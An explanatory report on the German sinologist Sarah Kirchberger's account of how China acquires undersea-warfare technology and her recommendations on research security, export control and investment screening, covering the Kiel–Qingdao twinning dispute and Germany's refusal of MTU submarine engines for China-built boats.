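# Sarah Kirchberger's recommendations for German and European security policy toward Chinese military technology

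## Who Sarah Kirchberger is and how she thinks China acquires military technology

Sarah Kirchberger is a German sinologist who studies China's navy and the industry that equips it. She is academic director of the Institute for Security Policy at Kiel University (ISPK), vice president of the German Maritime Institute and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. She argues that much of the technology in China's submarines reached the country lawfully, through purchases, licences, joint ventures and shared research. The Western firms and scientists involved often did not recognise the military use.

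According to Policy Forum's profile *Sarah Kirchberger*, she trained first as a specialist in Chinese domestic politics and took her doctorate in sinology in 2004. From 2007 to 2010 she worked as a naval analyst in the surface vessel division of the shipbuilder TKMS Blohm+Voss, where she followed naval developments worldwide together with engineers and sales executives. She then taught at the University of Hamburg and joined ISPK in 2017. Her shipyard experience shows in her writing, where she tends to ask whether a Chinese yard can build a given component and whether a foreign navy would trust it enough to buy it.

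### The testimony of April 2023

Kirchberger gave her fullest policy advice to an American audience, when she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) on 13 April 2023. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China and to recommend legislation. The hearing, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), dealt with export control (requiring a government licence for sensitive sales abroad) and investment screening (government review of foreign takeovers). Kirchberger sat on the second of three panels, which covered obstacles and breakthroughs in Chinese weapons development. She testified about undersea warfare, which involves fighting with submarines and underwater drones and hunting an opponent's.

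Her written statement, *China's Undersea Warfare* (2023), ends with a page of recommendations for Congress. There are five:

1. Industry needs clearer guidelines, and probably more help, in recognising technologies whose military use is not obvious.
2. Firms and laboratories should have a public database of the Chinese organisations that contribute to undersea warfare.
3. Intelligence and law enforcement officers should take executives through real cases in which export controls failed or did not exist.
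4. Civilian scientists who collect ocean data should learn what such data is worth to a submarine force.
5. Research institutions should have to meet a minimum standard of cyber security.

Only the fifth recommendation would require anyone to act. The others supply information, and none of the five adds an item to an export control list or tightens the rules on takeovers, although that was the theme of the hearing. This follows from her diagnosis that most of the transfer is legal and unnoticed, which makes noticing it the first task. The recommendations mention no American agency or statute and refer mostly to "Western" institutions, so they could easily be applied in other countries, but none is a proposal to the German government.

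A year later, she repeated most of the advice in a German article for the journal SIRIUS, *Chinas Fähigkeiten im Bereich der Unterwasser-Seekriegsführung* (2024) ("China's capabilities in undersea warfare"), and gave a European reason for it. She wrote that American submarines could decide a war over Taiwan, so Europe has no interest in carelessly strengthening China's undersea forces. The article is blunter than the testimony, calling for an end to transfers of knowledge and technology in this field.

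### How the technology arrives

Kirchberger's account of technology transfer starts with ordinary purchases. Between about 1980 and 1989, Western states sold China fairly modern naval equipment. She lists an American hull sonar supplied through Italy, two types of French sonar, French helicopters and American Black Hawks. After the Tiananmen massacre of June 1989, an arms embargo stopped these weapons sales. China could still buy many dual-use goods, which serve both civilian and military purposes, and it continued to receive marine diesels and equipment for mapping the seabed. Russia became the main supplier of complete systems, including twelve Kilo-class submarines between 1998 and 2006.

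In the SIRIUS article, she argues that China bought the Kilos mainly for the technology inside them. Chinese yards were already building their own submarine class at the time, and the Russian boats were so hard to run that Russian staff had to be stationed in China permanently. Later Chinese sonars and torpedoes drew on the Russian systems. Her argument is plausible, though a navy short of modern submarines might also have wanted twelve quiet boats for its fleet.

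Licensed production goes a step further than importing because the buyer learns to make the equipment. China's first anti-submarine helicopter, the Z-8, was a French model that China built under licence after importing a first batch of twelve from France. Chinese factories have also made German submarine diesel engines and Ukrainian gas turbines under licence.

Joint ventures pass on skills that no single product contains. All three Chinese yards that build submarines also build merchant ships, and partners from Japan, South Korea and France brought them modern design software and modular construction. Foreign customers helped pay for this modernization. Kirchberger cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, which counted at least 211 commercial orders at four dual-use yards between 2019 and 2021, 64 percent of them from foreign companies.

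Takeovers became easier after China began reorganising its arms industry in 1998. The state conglomerates set up publicly listed subsidiaries, which can raise money from domestic and foreign investors and buy or partner with foreign firms. These subsidiaries often change their names and shuffle their assets, so a foreign seller may struggle to find out who is buying.

Joint research is the least visible of the legal routes, since many of the scientists involved think of their work as robotics or climate science. Kirchberger's most striking example, which has no Western partner, is a series of symposia on polar acoustics where Russian and Chinese specialists have met since 2019 to work on listening and communication beneath the Arctic ice. The symposia have involved more than a hundred experts from some thirty military research facilities and companies.

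She discusses espionage and copying last. Chinese intelligence recruited the Estonian deputy director of NATO's undersea research centre in La Spezia in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2021. She also quotes a Russian news report about customs officers in Vladivostok who opened four containers of "scrap" bound for China and found high-strength steel cut from the hull of a nuclear submarine.

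The evidence for these routes is uneven. For imports and licences, Kirchberger can name the model and often the date. Joint ventures and shared research are harder to document, because nobody outside China can trace whether a design method used for a container ship was later used for a submarine hull. For these, she mostly shows that an opportunity existed and that the Chinese partner had military ties, and she writes that such contacts "may have" or "likely" contributed.

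Kirchberger describes how China uses the foreign technology it acquires with a Chinese term, "introduction, digestion, absorption, and re-innovation", which she takes from the defence analysts Kevin Pollpeter and Mark Stokes. Engineers obtain a foreign product, work out how it functions, learn to produce it at home and then develop it beyond the original. Pollpeter and Stokes list this as one of three approaches in the Chinese arms industry, alongside original innovation and the integration of existing technologies. Kirchberger thinks it has played an especially large part in submarine building.

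### The Stirling engine

Her clearest example is a Stirling engine from Sweden. An ordinary diesel-electric submarine has to come near the surface every two or three days to run its diesels and recharge its batteries, which is when an enemy is most likely to find it. A Stirling engine takes its heat from outside the cylinder, so it can run on fuel and stored oxygen while the submarine stays deep. This air-independent propulsion lets a Chinese Yuan-class submarine stay under for more than two weeks.

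Kirchberger writes that China imported Stirling engine technology from Sweden in the 1980s, apparently legally. China then took until about 2005 to turn this technology into a system fit for a submarine, even though the engine's principle is old and well understood.

The Swedish import seems to have given China something that Russia, its main supplier, could not. China learned much of its submarine design from Russia, but by Kirchberger's account Russia has not managed to develop an air-independent propulsion system of its own. Turning the purchase into a working weapon took two decades, which may be reassuring, but the delay also made the sale hard to assess. To judge it correctly in the 1980s, a licensing official would have had to foresee a Chinese submarine of 2005.

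A further difficulty involves the engine's current maker, Shanghai Qiyao Power Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary of a state institute for marine diesels. In the table at the end of her testimony, Kirchberger marks the institute as being on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence, but the subsidiary as apparently missing from it.

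### Military-civil fusion

A state policy called military-civil fusion underlies all these routes. In a report for the US Naval War College, *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (2023), Kirchberger describes it as a strategy for using civilian innovation to modernise the armed forces faster and to make China a technological superpower. Her example is the Bohai shipyard in Huludao, which builds all of China's nuclear-powered submarines and also takes commercial orders. In 2017 the yard's website still called it an "official research base" for "localizing" important technical equipment.

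Because China does not separate civilian from military marine research, Kirchberger argues that foreigners should treat every Chinese oceanographic project as potentially dual-use. Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, who heads US naval intelligence, went further before the same Commission in March 2026. According to the hearing transcript, *Part of Your World* (2026), he said that from the Chinese point of view nothing under the sea is solely commercial, and he recommended restricting both dual-use technologies and the access of ostensibly civilian researchers. Kirchberger's position is easier to defend, because China's policy implies that any project could serve the navy, but showing that every project does would require evidence for each one.

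### How far behind China is

In 2023 Kirchberger judged that China still trailed the United States and other leading submarine builders, mainly in propulsion, quieting and the command systems that crews use to run the boat and its weapons. Unlike South Korean boats, no Chinese submarine used fuel cells or lithium-ion batteries, although China leads the world in electric cars. China's missile submarines had a hump behind the tower that made them louder at speed than Soviet boats of the 1970s. In 2016 a professor in Wuhan had estimated that China was thirty years behind the United States in submarine detection.

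She nevertheless thought the gap was shrinking, and her main reason was geography. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines must pass through straits between Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, where the United States and its allies keep close watch and would detect a loud boat. Because of that handicap, undersea warfare has political backing at the highest level in Beijing, and she expected funding to continue even if the economy slowed. The biggest unknown was whether Russia would share its best reactors and quieting methods. It had so far held them back, but the war in Ukraine was making it more dependent on China. In 2024 she named the same three weaknesses again. She added that two American analysts, Christopher Carlson and Howard Wang, suspected that a 2010 Russian-Chinese agreement on floating nuclear power plants and icebreakers had also given China details of a Russian submarine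 reactor.

Newer evidence supports the trend more than it supports the list of weaknesses. Kirchberger had suggested that small batches of slightly altered boats point to remaining flaws in a design, while a longer series points to the Chinese navy's satisfaction with it. According to the written statement of Brookes (2026), *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*, China has launched at least six of an expected eight attack submarines of the newest Shang type since 2022, so by her test the navy seems fairly satisfied with the design. These submarines have vertical launch tubes for cruise missiles and a shrouded propulsor that reduces noise. In 2023, she could only call these features speculative for the next generation. The Commission's vice chair counted ten launches of nuclear submarines in five years, compared with three in the previous five.

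Brookes also reports that China is switching from building diesel-electric submarines to building only nuclear ones. If that is right, the weaknesses in diesels and fuel cells will matter less for new Chinese boats, but they will still matter for exports and for the more than fifty conventional submarines in service. He expects China to have up to 80 submarines by 2035, about half of them nuclear, and thinks the fleet may credibly challenge American dominance in the region by 2040.

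None of the American witnesses thought that China had caught up. Brookes told the Commission that "China understands it is behind". Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US submarine force, says in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) that he expects Chinese seabed sensors to narrow the margin of American stealth in certain straits and approaches, but not to make the sea transparent. Erickson (2026), a professor at the Naval War College, still sees major American advantages in stealth, experience and surveillance. Both admirals were asking Congress to invest in their own forces, which gave them a reason to stress the threat, so their admission that the US still leads carries some weight. On 6 July 2026 China fired a ballistic missile from a submarine into the South Pacific, apparently the first such long-range launch it has publicly acknowledged since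 1982, as Erickson notes in *China's Nuclear Submarine Development Quest* (2026). The launch provides evidence about the missile but little about how quiet the submarine was.

### What she cannot see

Kirchberger works from satellite images, Chinese technical journals, news reports, company websites, job advertisements, arms fair brochures and anonymous interviews with people in industry and the military. She has not seen Western navies' classified measurements of Chinese submarines or China's internal assessments, and in the testimony she calls the resulting gap in knowledge "likely considerable".

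Kirchberger's assessments could overstate or understate China's capabilities. In her Naval War College report, she points out that Beijing hides technical details, advertises breakthroughs and routinely spreads disinformation about its weapons programmes. She relies on Chinese engineers who admit problems in their own journals, which is sensible because they have little reason to flatter foreign readers. But they may have reason to stress unsolved problems if they hope for funding to solve them. Her judgement that propulsion and quieting are weak is therefore a more reliable guide to which problems are hardest for China than to how far behind it is.

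### Who decides in Germany

Applying her advice in Germany involves more than one authority. The federal government decides on export licences and can forbid foreign takeovers. In cases Kirchberger discusses, it refused a licence for a submarine engine and blocked the sale of a gas turbine business. Universities choose their own research partners, and the constitution protects their academic freedom, so changing research partnerships depends on many separate institutions. The government can still encourage or discourage these partnerships. In the SIRIUS article, Kirchberger recalls that a marine research centre in Kiel worked with Chinese institutes for years with the government's explicit support.

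## Research security: ocean science and the plan to twin Kiel with Qingdao

In May 2015 a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences visited GEOMAR, the marine research centre in Kiel, with a delegation. According to GEOMAR's website, the guests learned about its work in underwater acoustics, electromagnetics and robotics, and about uses such as mapping the seabed and studying natural hazards. Kirchberger quotes the website in her SIRIUS article because anti-submarine warfare draws on the same fields. She does not suggest that GEOMAR broke any rule. Research security, the effort to keep scientific cooperation from giving sensitive knowledge to a foreign military, has to deal mostly with legal, public contacts like this one.

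### Why ocean data matters to a submarine

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submarines and the forces that hunt them rely on sound. Sound travels faster in warm or salty water and under high pressure, and it bends towards water where it travels more slowly. Where warm water lies above cold, this bending can direct a submarine's noise away from a surface ship, creating a zone where the submarine is hard to hear. Elsewhere, the layers trap sound in a channel, where it travels long distances. Anyone who has measured the temperature and salinity of a sea area can calculate where these zones and channels lie.

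A map of the seafloor helps a submarine commander avoid running aground and helps the other side decide where to place hydrophones (underwater microphones). Hydrophones also pick up whales, earthquakes and other sounds in the sea, so a crew that knows how loud an area normally is can judge how fast it can go without standing out from the background noise.

Kirchberger therefore told the USCC that any research producing such data could become dual-use. Some Chinese military authors agree. In a 2020 paper, PLA researchers described how important basic ocean research is for submarine warfare, and Kirchberger reports that Chinese military authors have called for relevant data from civilian marine science to be made available to the armed forces. This is better evidence than she has for most joint research, where she has to infer a military interest from a partner's affiliation, but it doesn't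 show which data the navy has used.

Kirchberger's main example is a cloud platform for ocean data and artificial intelligence, which the Institute of Oceanology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched in 2021. According to a Chinese news report she quotes, it includes 353 sets of survey data from ships, 59 from moored instruments and six from satellites, plus 500 sets of software for ocean and atmospheric science. Users can also analyse large amounts of data and develop AI applications on the platform. Kirchberger considers its value for undersea warfare obvious. A model that predicts temperature layers for climate research also produces the data a sonar operator needs to predict the path of sound.

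But the same news report calls the platform's data "open and shared", which complicates any case for restricting cooperation. The Chinese navy can download public data whether or not a German institute has a Chinese partner. Kirchberger's warning applies most strongly to what joint projects provide beyond public data, such as experience with instruments, methods of analysis and access to unpublished measurements.

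### Two German co-authors

Kirchberger gives two examples of German researchers who published with risky partners. In 2019 the journal *Ocean Engineering* published a study of the onboard software that controls hybrid underwater robots. Its Chinese authors worked at institutions including Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and Shanghai Jiaotong University. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) rates these institutions as "high risk" in its Defence Universities Tracker, a public database of Chinese universities and their military ties. One co-author came from the computer science and electrical engineering department of Jacobs University in Bremen, now called Constructor University.

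In the other example, a well-known German climate modeller published a paper in 2021 with Chinese specialists in underwater acoustics, whose background was also "high risk". The paper presents a mathematical model of how sound travels under water. The modeller also acknowledged Russian state funding.

Kirchberger calls this kind of evidence anecdotal. She writes that in several similar cases Western scientists were "likely unaware" of the military implications. In the German article a year later, she says only that they may have been unaware. She offers no evidence about what either researcher knew, though the title of the second paper names underwater acoustic propagation, so its subject was clear. The two papers also don't show that the Chinese navy gained anything. Both appeared in international journals, where Chinese engineers could have read the results anyway. If there was a loss,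 it probably came from what the German partners taught their colleagues during the work.

In 2022 a group of European newsrooms published the China Science Investigation, which counted nearly 3,000 papers that researchers in Europe had written with colleagues at Chinese institutions linked to the military. The German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk took part and later reported how German universities reacted. The count shows that the two cases are not isolated, but it is only weak evidence of harm, since a joint paper may be about anything from cancer to missile guidance.

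### A public database of companies and institutes

Kirchberger proposes a comprehensive public database of organisations known to contribute to Chinese undersea warfare, including civilian companies, so that researchers and firms can check potential partners before signing anything. It would list the organisations' various names and their shareholdings in one another.

The company known as China Haiphong shows how hard such a search can be without help. It develops underwater communication equipment and autonomous underwater vehicles, or self-steering drones. It began in 1993 as Gansu Sanxing Petrochemical, went public in 1996 and became China Electronics Guangtong in 2004. It took its present name in 2018. Its full English name, CSSC China Marine Information Electronics Company, resembles none of the earlier ones. In 2019 it bought three companies outright and stakes of 49 to 62 percent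 in three others.

One of the companies it bought in 2019, Haisheng Technology, makes equipment for underwater acoustic detection and navigation. Kirchberger's table of Chinese organisations lists Haisheng as a subsidiary of a state institute in Hangzhou that runs a key sonar laboratory. As with the maker of the Stirling engine, the parent institute is on the Entity List, but Haisheng and China Haiphong apparently are not. A Western supplier who checked only that list in 2023 might have cleared both companies.

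Companies don't always change their names to hide what they do. China Haiphong's short name in Chinese means roughly "China coastal defence", so Chinese readers would have found its business easier to guess after 2018 than before. But renaming causes difficulty for foreign partners because old contracts, patents and publications carry the old names.

Kirchberger calls the Australian tracker a good start because it covers research institutions well, but finds its coverage of businesses weaker. This gap matters in underwater robotics, a field that has grown quickly and in which companies do much of the work. She cites the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who found a 2019 list of 159 projects on autonomous underwater vehicles at more than forty Chinese universities. Only fifteen universities had been active in the field four years earlier. Another Chinese catalogue listed 48 universities and 45 companies.

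Kirchberger's own table is a small version of the database she has in mind. It lists 33 organisations with their Chinese and English names, line of work and Entity List status. Much of it comes from a report that a Chinese securities firm wrote for investors, and she filled in the rest from company websites and job advertisements. It is evidently possible to build a larger database from open sources. Keeping it current would be harder, because companies rename themselves and trade subsidiaries, and a published entry might give them another reason to do so. Kirchberger does not say who should run the database or pay for it.

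It would also have made little difference in the two German cases, because the existing tracker already covers the partners' military ties. Researchers have to think of checking the tracker, and Kirchberger relies on a separate proposal for that, which is to teach civilian scientists how useful their data is to a submarine force.

### Compulsory cyber security

Kirchberger points out that many universities are underfunded and lack protections against theft that are standard in industry, such as two-factor authentication for email (a password plus a second proof of identity, like a code from a phone). She would require research institutions to adopt a minimum of such protections, which is her only compulsory measure. She also wants the security services to approach researchers with help before anything has happened, for instance through group training. In her German article she adds that researchers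 at particular risk should have a named contact.

This is the easiest of her proposals to defend because it costs little and does not restrict researchers' choice of partners. It also does the least to address the problem she identifies. If most knowledge reaches China legally, a stronger password policy will stop only a small part of the flow. It would protect unpublished data and correspondence but would not have affected either of the co-authored papers.

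In Germany the obligation would probably have to come from the sixteen state governments, because the states are responsible for universities. Matthias Stepan and colleagues describe this division of powers as a severe limit on national solutions in *The Role of German Universities in Academic Engagement with China* (2024). They also give an example of the contact with the security services that Kirchberger wants. A university became suspicious of a Chinese applicant for a doctorate in mathematics and reported him to the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence service. He applied to five other German universities, failed the screening and did not get a visa.

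### The plan to twin Kiel with Qingdao

A plan to twin Kiel with the northern Chinese port of Qingdao gave Kirchberger's institute a chance to test this sort of argument in its own city. The political scientist Tim Hildebrandt recounts the plan's history in *The Role of Cities in German China Policy*, published by China Observers. The two cities signed a memorandum on sailing cooperation in 2006. Over the following years, Kiel sought closer economic ties with China and academic cooperation between its university and Chinese institutions, and worked on its own China strategy. The city council then decided to prepare a formal partnership with Qingdao, and the two cities were in talks by early 2023.

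Both cities matter to their countries' navies. A German navy flotilla is based in Kiel, and ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems builds its submarines there, according to Baird Maritime. Qingdao is a military port and a centre of Chinese ocean research. According to the sources Kirchberger cites, it also has a development base for underwater vehicles and in 2018 hosted the first forum on military-civil fusion in the AI industry.

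Soon after the talks began, the conservative CDU, then in opposition on the council, and ISPK spoke out against the plan. They argued that China could use the partnership to obtain knowledge, technology and security-related information in a field where both cities specialise. Hildebrandt attributes this criticism to the institute as a whole and quotes none of its members. Kirchberger testified in Washington that spring, but she doesn't mention the twinning plan in her testimony or her 2024 article, although she discusses research institutes in Qingdao in both. The reasoning is close to hers, but the warning should be credited to ISPK.

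Despite the objections, the SSW, a regional party with seats on the council, said in a press release on 20 April 2023 that it stood by the decision to prepare the partnership. In *Städtepartnerschaft mit Qingdao sensibel und sorgfältig diskutieren* (2023) ("Discuss the twinning with Qingdao sensitively and carefully"), the party asked for guidelines and for an explanation of how Kiel would prevent espionage and unwanted technology transfer. It also asked the city to define a red line in case China's position on Taiwan or the war in Ukraine hardened. Two days before the local elections in May, the council voted again to continue the talks and rejected a CDU request to suspend them, as Table.Media's *Kiel debates partnership with Qingdao* (2023) reports.

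The Greens won the election, and by 13 July they and the Social Democrats, who were about to govern the city together, had given up the plan. In *Aus für Qingdao-Partnerschaft* ("The end of the Qingdao partnership", 2023), the SSW now supported dropping it. The party called China a dictatorship and a systemic rival, and it wanted Kiel to concentrate on its partnership with the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The German federal government's China strategy, dated 13 July, also describes China as a systemic rival, as well as a partner and competitor (Bundesregierung, 2023).

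ISPK's warning helped turn a local project into a national controversy, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the plan being dropped. The council had voted to continue even after concerns about espionage became public, and the reversal came only after an election and the involvement of federal politicians. Concerns about human rights, Taiwan and Ukraine also counted against the partnership. The critics described a risk and did not have to show that any knowledge had leaked through earlier contacts. That is a reasonable basis for declining a new agreement, but a weak one for judging the old ones. Dropping the plan left research cooperation largely unchanged, since universities and institutes such as GEOMAR do not need a city partnership to work with China.

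### What withdrawal would cost

Hildebrandt accepts much of the security argument. He counts 84 German cities that cooperate with Chinese partners and sees a strong imbalance, because German cities mostly look for business while Chinese cities serve the foreign policy of a centralised state. German municipalities often lack the staff to examine such ties critically, and they do not have to report their foreign partnerships to a central office. The constitution makes foreign policy mainly a federal responsibility, but the federal government does not supervise what each municipality does.

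He nevertheless opposes top-down control. He argues that Germany's federal system deserves respect and that cities have legitimate interests in trade and in contacts between ordinary people. He would rather train mayors and officials to recognise risks, give cities money for the task and let them take part in setting security policy. Kirchberger recommends something similar for companies and scientists. The weakness of his approach is that a city short of investment has a reason to judge its own partnership leniently, however well trained its officials are, and in Kiel the warning came from outside the town hall.

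Stepan and colleagues argue more broadly against German universities withdrawing from cooperation with China. They conducted 49 interviews with researchers and administrators in the Ruhr area and the Frankfurt region, and report more than 1,300 formal partnerships between German and Chinese universities. They conclude that disengagement is "not a viable solution", because climate change and public health require joint work and because many disciplines would lose access to leading research. They found no sign that the universities depended on Chinese money, which makes the scientific argument more credible. But many of their interviewees work with China themselves, and interviews cannot measure how much science Germany would lose. Both regions lie far from the sea, so the study provides little evidence about oceanography.

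Its findings on how universities work are more useful for judging Kirchberger's remedies. Very few universities in the Frankfurt region had a sophisticated system for recording and monitoring their Chinese partnerships, and many university leaders in the Ruhr said they had no overview of theirs. Administrators have little influence over cooperation when no money passes through the university's accounts and there is no formal agreement. Co-authorship, where Kirchberger found her two German cases, usually involves neither. One interviewee said the administration could not forbid cooperation with China unless somebody had demonstrably broken a specific control law.

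Practice has been moving in the direction Kirchberger favours. Stepan and colleagues, who draw on documents up to May 2025, report that universities increasingly check their partners and that administrators have become more active, mostly in limiting cooperation. North Rhine-Westphalia's higher education law has a clause on partnerships that endanger public safety. In May 2024 the Council of the European Union issued a non-binding recommendation that member states help research organisations assess such risks. Stepan and colleagues want more European coordination, including common standards for assessing risk.

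Stepan and colleagues also want universities to set red lines for research with possible military uses, so they are closer to Kirchberger than their defence of cooperation suggests. The two positions are hardest to reconcile in ocean science. Stepan and colleagues name climate change as a main reason to keep working with China, while Kirchberger would treat every Chinese oceanographic project as potentially dual-use and wants to stop transfers that help undersea warfare. The same ocean temperature profile can serve both climate research and undersea warfare. Restricting work on underwater acoustics, robotics and unpublished seabed surveys would leave much climate research untouched, but somebody would still have to examine the partner in each case. One university in the study decided to pay an outside firm to help with this, while others lack the money and would benefit most from a free database.

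## Export control and investment screening: submarine engines and the sale of German firms

Kirchberger told the USCC that German diesel engines power China's own conventional submarines. China has built the engine, the MTU 396, under licence from the German manufacturer MTU for decades. Her table lists the factory, Shaanxi Diesel Engine Heavy Industry, as apparently missing from the American Entity List.

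### The Thai submarine

In May 2017 Thailand ordered an S26T, the export version of China's Yuan class, for delivery in 2023. According to Defense News' *After dillydallying Thailand proceeds with Chinese built submarine* (2025), the Thai government insisted on German-made MTU 396 engines, and both sides assumed China could easily get them. Germany then refused the export licence. Kirchberger writes that the deal stalled in 2022, while Naval Technology dates the German restriction to 2021.

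China offered its own engine, the CHD620, instead. The Thai navy hesitated because the design was not "proven", and Kirchberger infers that no Chinese submarine had ever used it. She calls this an unexpected bottleneck. A German submarine designer told her that such engines are "relatively old" technology and not too complicated to master. When she asked what might worry a customer, the designer suggested the system that expels exhaust underwater while the submarine draws air through a snorkel, where a fault could endanger the crew.

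Defense News reached the same conclusion two years later, reasoning that China would not have needed to test the engine specially for Thailand if its own navy already used it. The inference supports only a narrow claim of dependence on Germany. China needed Berlin's approval because Thailand wanted German-made engines. For its own boats, China could turn to the factory in Shaanxi, and a German refusal would stop that supply only if the factory still needed German parts. Kirchberger does not say whether it does. Siemon Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Defense News that it is unclear how many of these engines China builds and how many it buys. MTU did not answer the outlet's questions.

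Germany's reasons are also unclear. The government pointed Defense News to the June 1989 European declaration that established the arms embargo. But Germany had let China have similar engines for years, and Wezeman did not consider them especially sensitive. He thought Berlin might have become stricter about dual-use goods for China's military, or might have objected to Thailand, where the army had seized power in 2014. Germany had previously blocked engines for Thai armoured vehicles. *China launches Pakistan's Hangor submarine, despite engine row with Germany* (Ansari, 2024) reports that Germany also refused the same engine for Pakistan's Chinese submarines, which an objection to Thailand alone would not explain. Neither Germany nor Pakistan had confirmed the final decision at that point.

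### How the sale ended

Thailand accepted the Chinese engine after China ran it on a test bench for more than 6,000 hours and the Thai navy judged its quality comparable to the German original. Baird Maritime's *Delivery of Royal Thai Navy's new Chinese-built submarine set for 2028* reports that the Thai cabinet approved the change on 5 August 2025 and that the two sides signed the amended contract in Beijing on 16 September. The amendment extended the builder's deadline by 1,217 days.

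China also agreed to compensation in kind that Defense News values at 24.7 million dollars, including support for submarine simulators and a warranty of eight years instead of two. Thailand had already paid about 237 million dollars for a boat that was 64 percent complete, so cancelling would have been expensive. The navy therefore had reasons to accept the engine other than its quality.

In November 2025 an official of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the builder's parent company, told Grevatt (*Defense & Security 2025*) that Thailand had fully approved the engine and that workers were fitting it. He expected Thailand to wait to see how the first boat performed before ordering more. *中泰簽署S-26T潛艦補充協議! 中延長保固至8年 首艘預計2028年交付*, a Taiwanese news report by 程 from October 2026, still gives 2028 as the delivery date and adds that the Thai navy may test the engine's power, noise and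 durability several times before then.

Pakistan may have put the engine to sea first. In 2015 it ordered eight Hangor-class submarines, which are also based on the Yuan class and, according to Defense News, use the same model of CHD620. *Pakistan's first Chinese submarine set to boost naval capability* (Pasricha, 2026) reports that the first entered service on 30 April 2026 at a ceremony in the Chinese port of Sanya. The four boats that China is building for Pakistan were due by 2023 and should now all be in service by 2028.

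Experts disagree about how good the engine is. Aaron Amick, a former American submariner, told Ansari that it is essentially a poorly made copy of the MTU 396 that needs almost constant repair after a few hundred hours. He offered no measurements, and the bench test seems to contradict him, but the seller ran that test. A few years of use in Pakistani submarines should provide better evidence than Amick's account or the bench test.

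Germany's refusal seems to have both exposed a Chinese weakness and helped China overcome it. Without the refusal, outsiders might never have learned that China lacked a proven submarine diesel of its own. The dispute delayed China's deal with Thailand by five years, led to a compensation package and somewhat damaged China's reputation as a supplier. But China could offer the CHD620 soon after the refusal, so its engineers must have started work on it earlier. Germany's decision led to a long test programme for the engine and gave it at least one foreign customer, probably two, who would otherwise have had German engines, and China can now offer a submarine for export without German approval.

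Something similar had happened with ship turbines. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 13 2023 Hearing Transcript* (2023), Kirchberger recalled that the United States supplied China with gas turbines for warships until 1989, and that China then switched to building Ukrainian ones under licence. China thus replaced one foreign design with another, whereas the CHD620 is at least nominally Chinese.

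China's own Yuan-class submarines may still use MTU diesels, according to a claim repeated in IANS's *Pakistan's Hangor submarines expose deepening reliance on China* (November 2026). The claim comes from a little-known outlet and may repeat older reports. If it is true, the refusal has so far affected China's customers more than its navy. That would not make the refusal a mistake, since an embargo can also keep a country from contributing to another's weapons, even if the buyer finds a substitute.

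### Sonar for mapping the seabed

Kirchberger describes sales of multibeam sonar that nobody refused. A multibeam echosounder sends a fan of sound pulses towards the seabed and uses the echoes to calculate the depth across a wide strip. Geologists and cable companies use the resulting maps, as do submarine crews.

Her first example is the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. A 2021 Chinese research paper lists its multibeam sonar as the main instrument in a survey that greatly improved knowledge of the seafloor in the northeastern and central South China Sea. Records show that Teledyne RESON, another Western maker, delivered advanced equipment to the Qingdao Institute of Marine Geology and the Guangzhou Marine Geological Survey, including a profiler that images the layers beneath the seabed. A second Norwegian company, Norbit, supplied an echosounder to two government research bodies, and a 2022 study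 used it with a Teledyne model to evaluate mapping software.

The Teledyne model also has the clearest military connection. The manufacturer announced in 2018 that its echosounder was a "key component" of the M80B, a Chinese unmanned boat that had surveyed five square kilometres of Antarctic waters. Kirchberger cites the analyst Elsa Kania, who told the USCC in 2019 that a PLA naval surveying institute had helped develop the boat. In the other cases the known users were civilian, and Kirchberger writes only that the deliveries "may have inadvertently contributed" to Chinese undersea warfare.

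Export control lists mostly describe goods by their performance, and the European dual-use list already includes some seabed-mapping sonars above certain thresholds. Kirchberger does not say whether the models sold exceeded those thresholds or whether the sellers had licences. The list may therefore not have covered these instruments, or officials may have approved the sales because the buyer was a geological survey. A longer list would solve the first problem, but it would not help officials judge whether a geological survey will share its maps with the navy.

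### Guidance and workshops

Kirchberger wants clearer guidance for industry on components that are critical or difficult to make and that would considerably improve an opponent's undersea forces. Writing it would require knowing where China is struggling, which can be difficult to find out. Western specialists, for example, considered the submarine diesel old technology and learned that it was a bottleneck for China only when a customer complained.

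Kirchberger proposes workshops on failed export controls, led by intelligence and police officers, for the people who handle daily business with foreign partners. She argues that a fixed checklist would soon be out of date because methods of acquiring technology keep changing. Her model is Finland, where she grew up and where key people from all parts of society attend national defence courses. She notes that the Finnish courses prepare participants for crises in general, while hers would deal with the military uses of industrial products.

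At the hearing, Randall Schriver, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission with experience in anti-submarine warfare, doubted that workshops would win over private companies. Kirchberger conceded that the idea might sound "a little bit naïve" but defended it, drawing on her years in naval shipbuilding. She said that individual employees make the decisions, often under a tight deadline and without national security in mind. She added that companies need regulation, accountability and clear limits as well as awareness.

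That answer is more convincing than her written advice, which includes no new legal limit on sales. The sonar sales show why a limit may be necessary. Teledyne advertised its part in the Chinese boat, so at least some people in the company knew who was using the product, though a workshop might have told them about the PLA institute. But several Western firms sell comparable echosounders, and a firm that gives up a Chinese contract for reasons of conscience may just lose it to a competitor. Shared rules among allies would reduce that problem.

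Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another witness on her panel, argued that Washington spends too much time debating which goods to restrict and too little on the agency that enforces the restrictions, whose analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. He and his colleagues proposed giving the agency another $44.6 million a year. Allen also approved of the American chip controls of October 2022 because they apply to all of China, so officials do not have to identify a military user. He expected other technologies to need the same treatment.

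With a China-wide export rule, a sonar maker would not have to trace its customer's military connections, a task Kirchberger wants to make easier. But the rule would also block sales to climate researchers and offshore wind companies. Such rules work best where a few allied countries control the supply, which is more true of chip-making machines than of echosounders or diesel engines.

The engineer Chad Ohlandt gave an example of companies protecting their knowledge without any new law. When Schriver asked why China had struggled for so long with fighter jet engines, Ohlandt said that engine makers had always distrusted their rivals and kept their methods as trade secrets, even from joint-venture partners. This supports Kirchberger's view that habits inside companies matter, but the engine makers were protecting their profits, and a workshop would have to appeal to a weaker motive.

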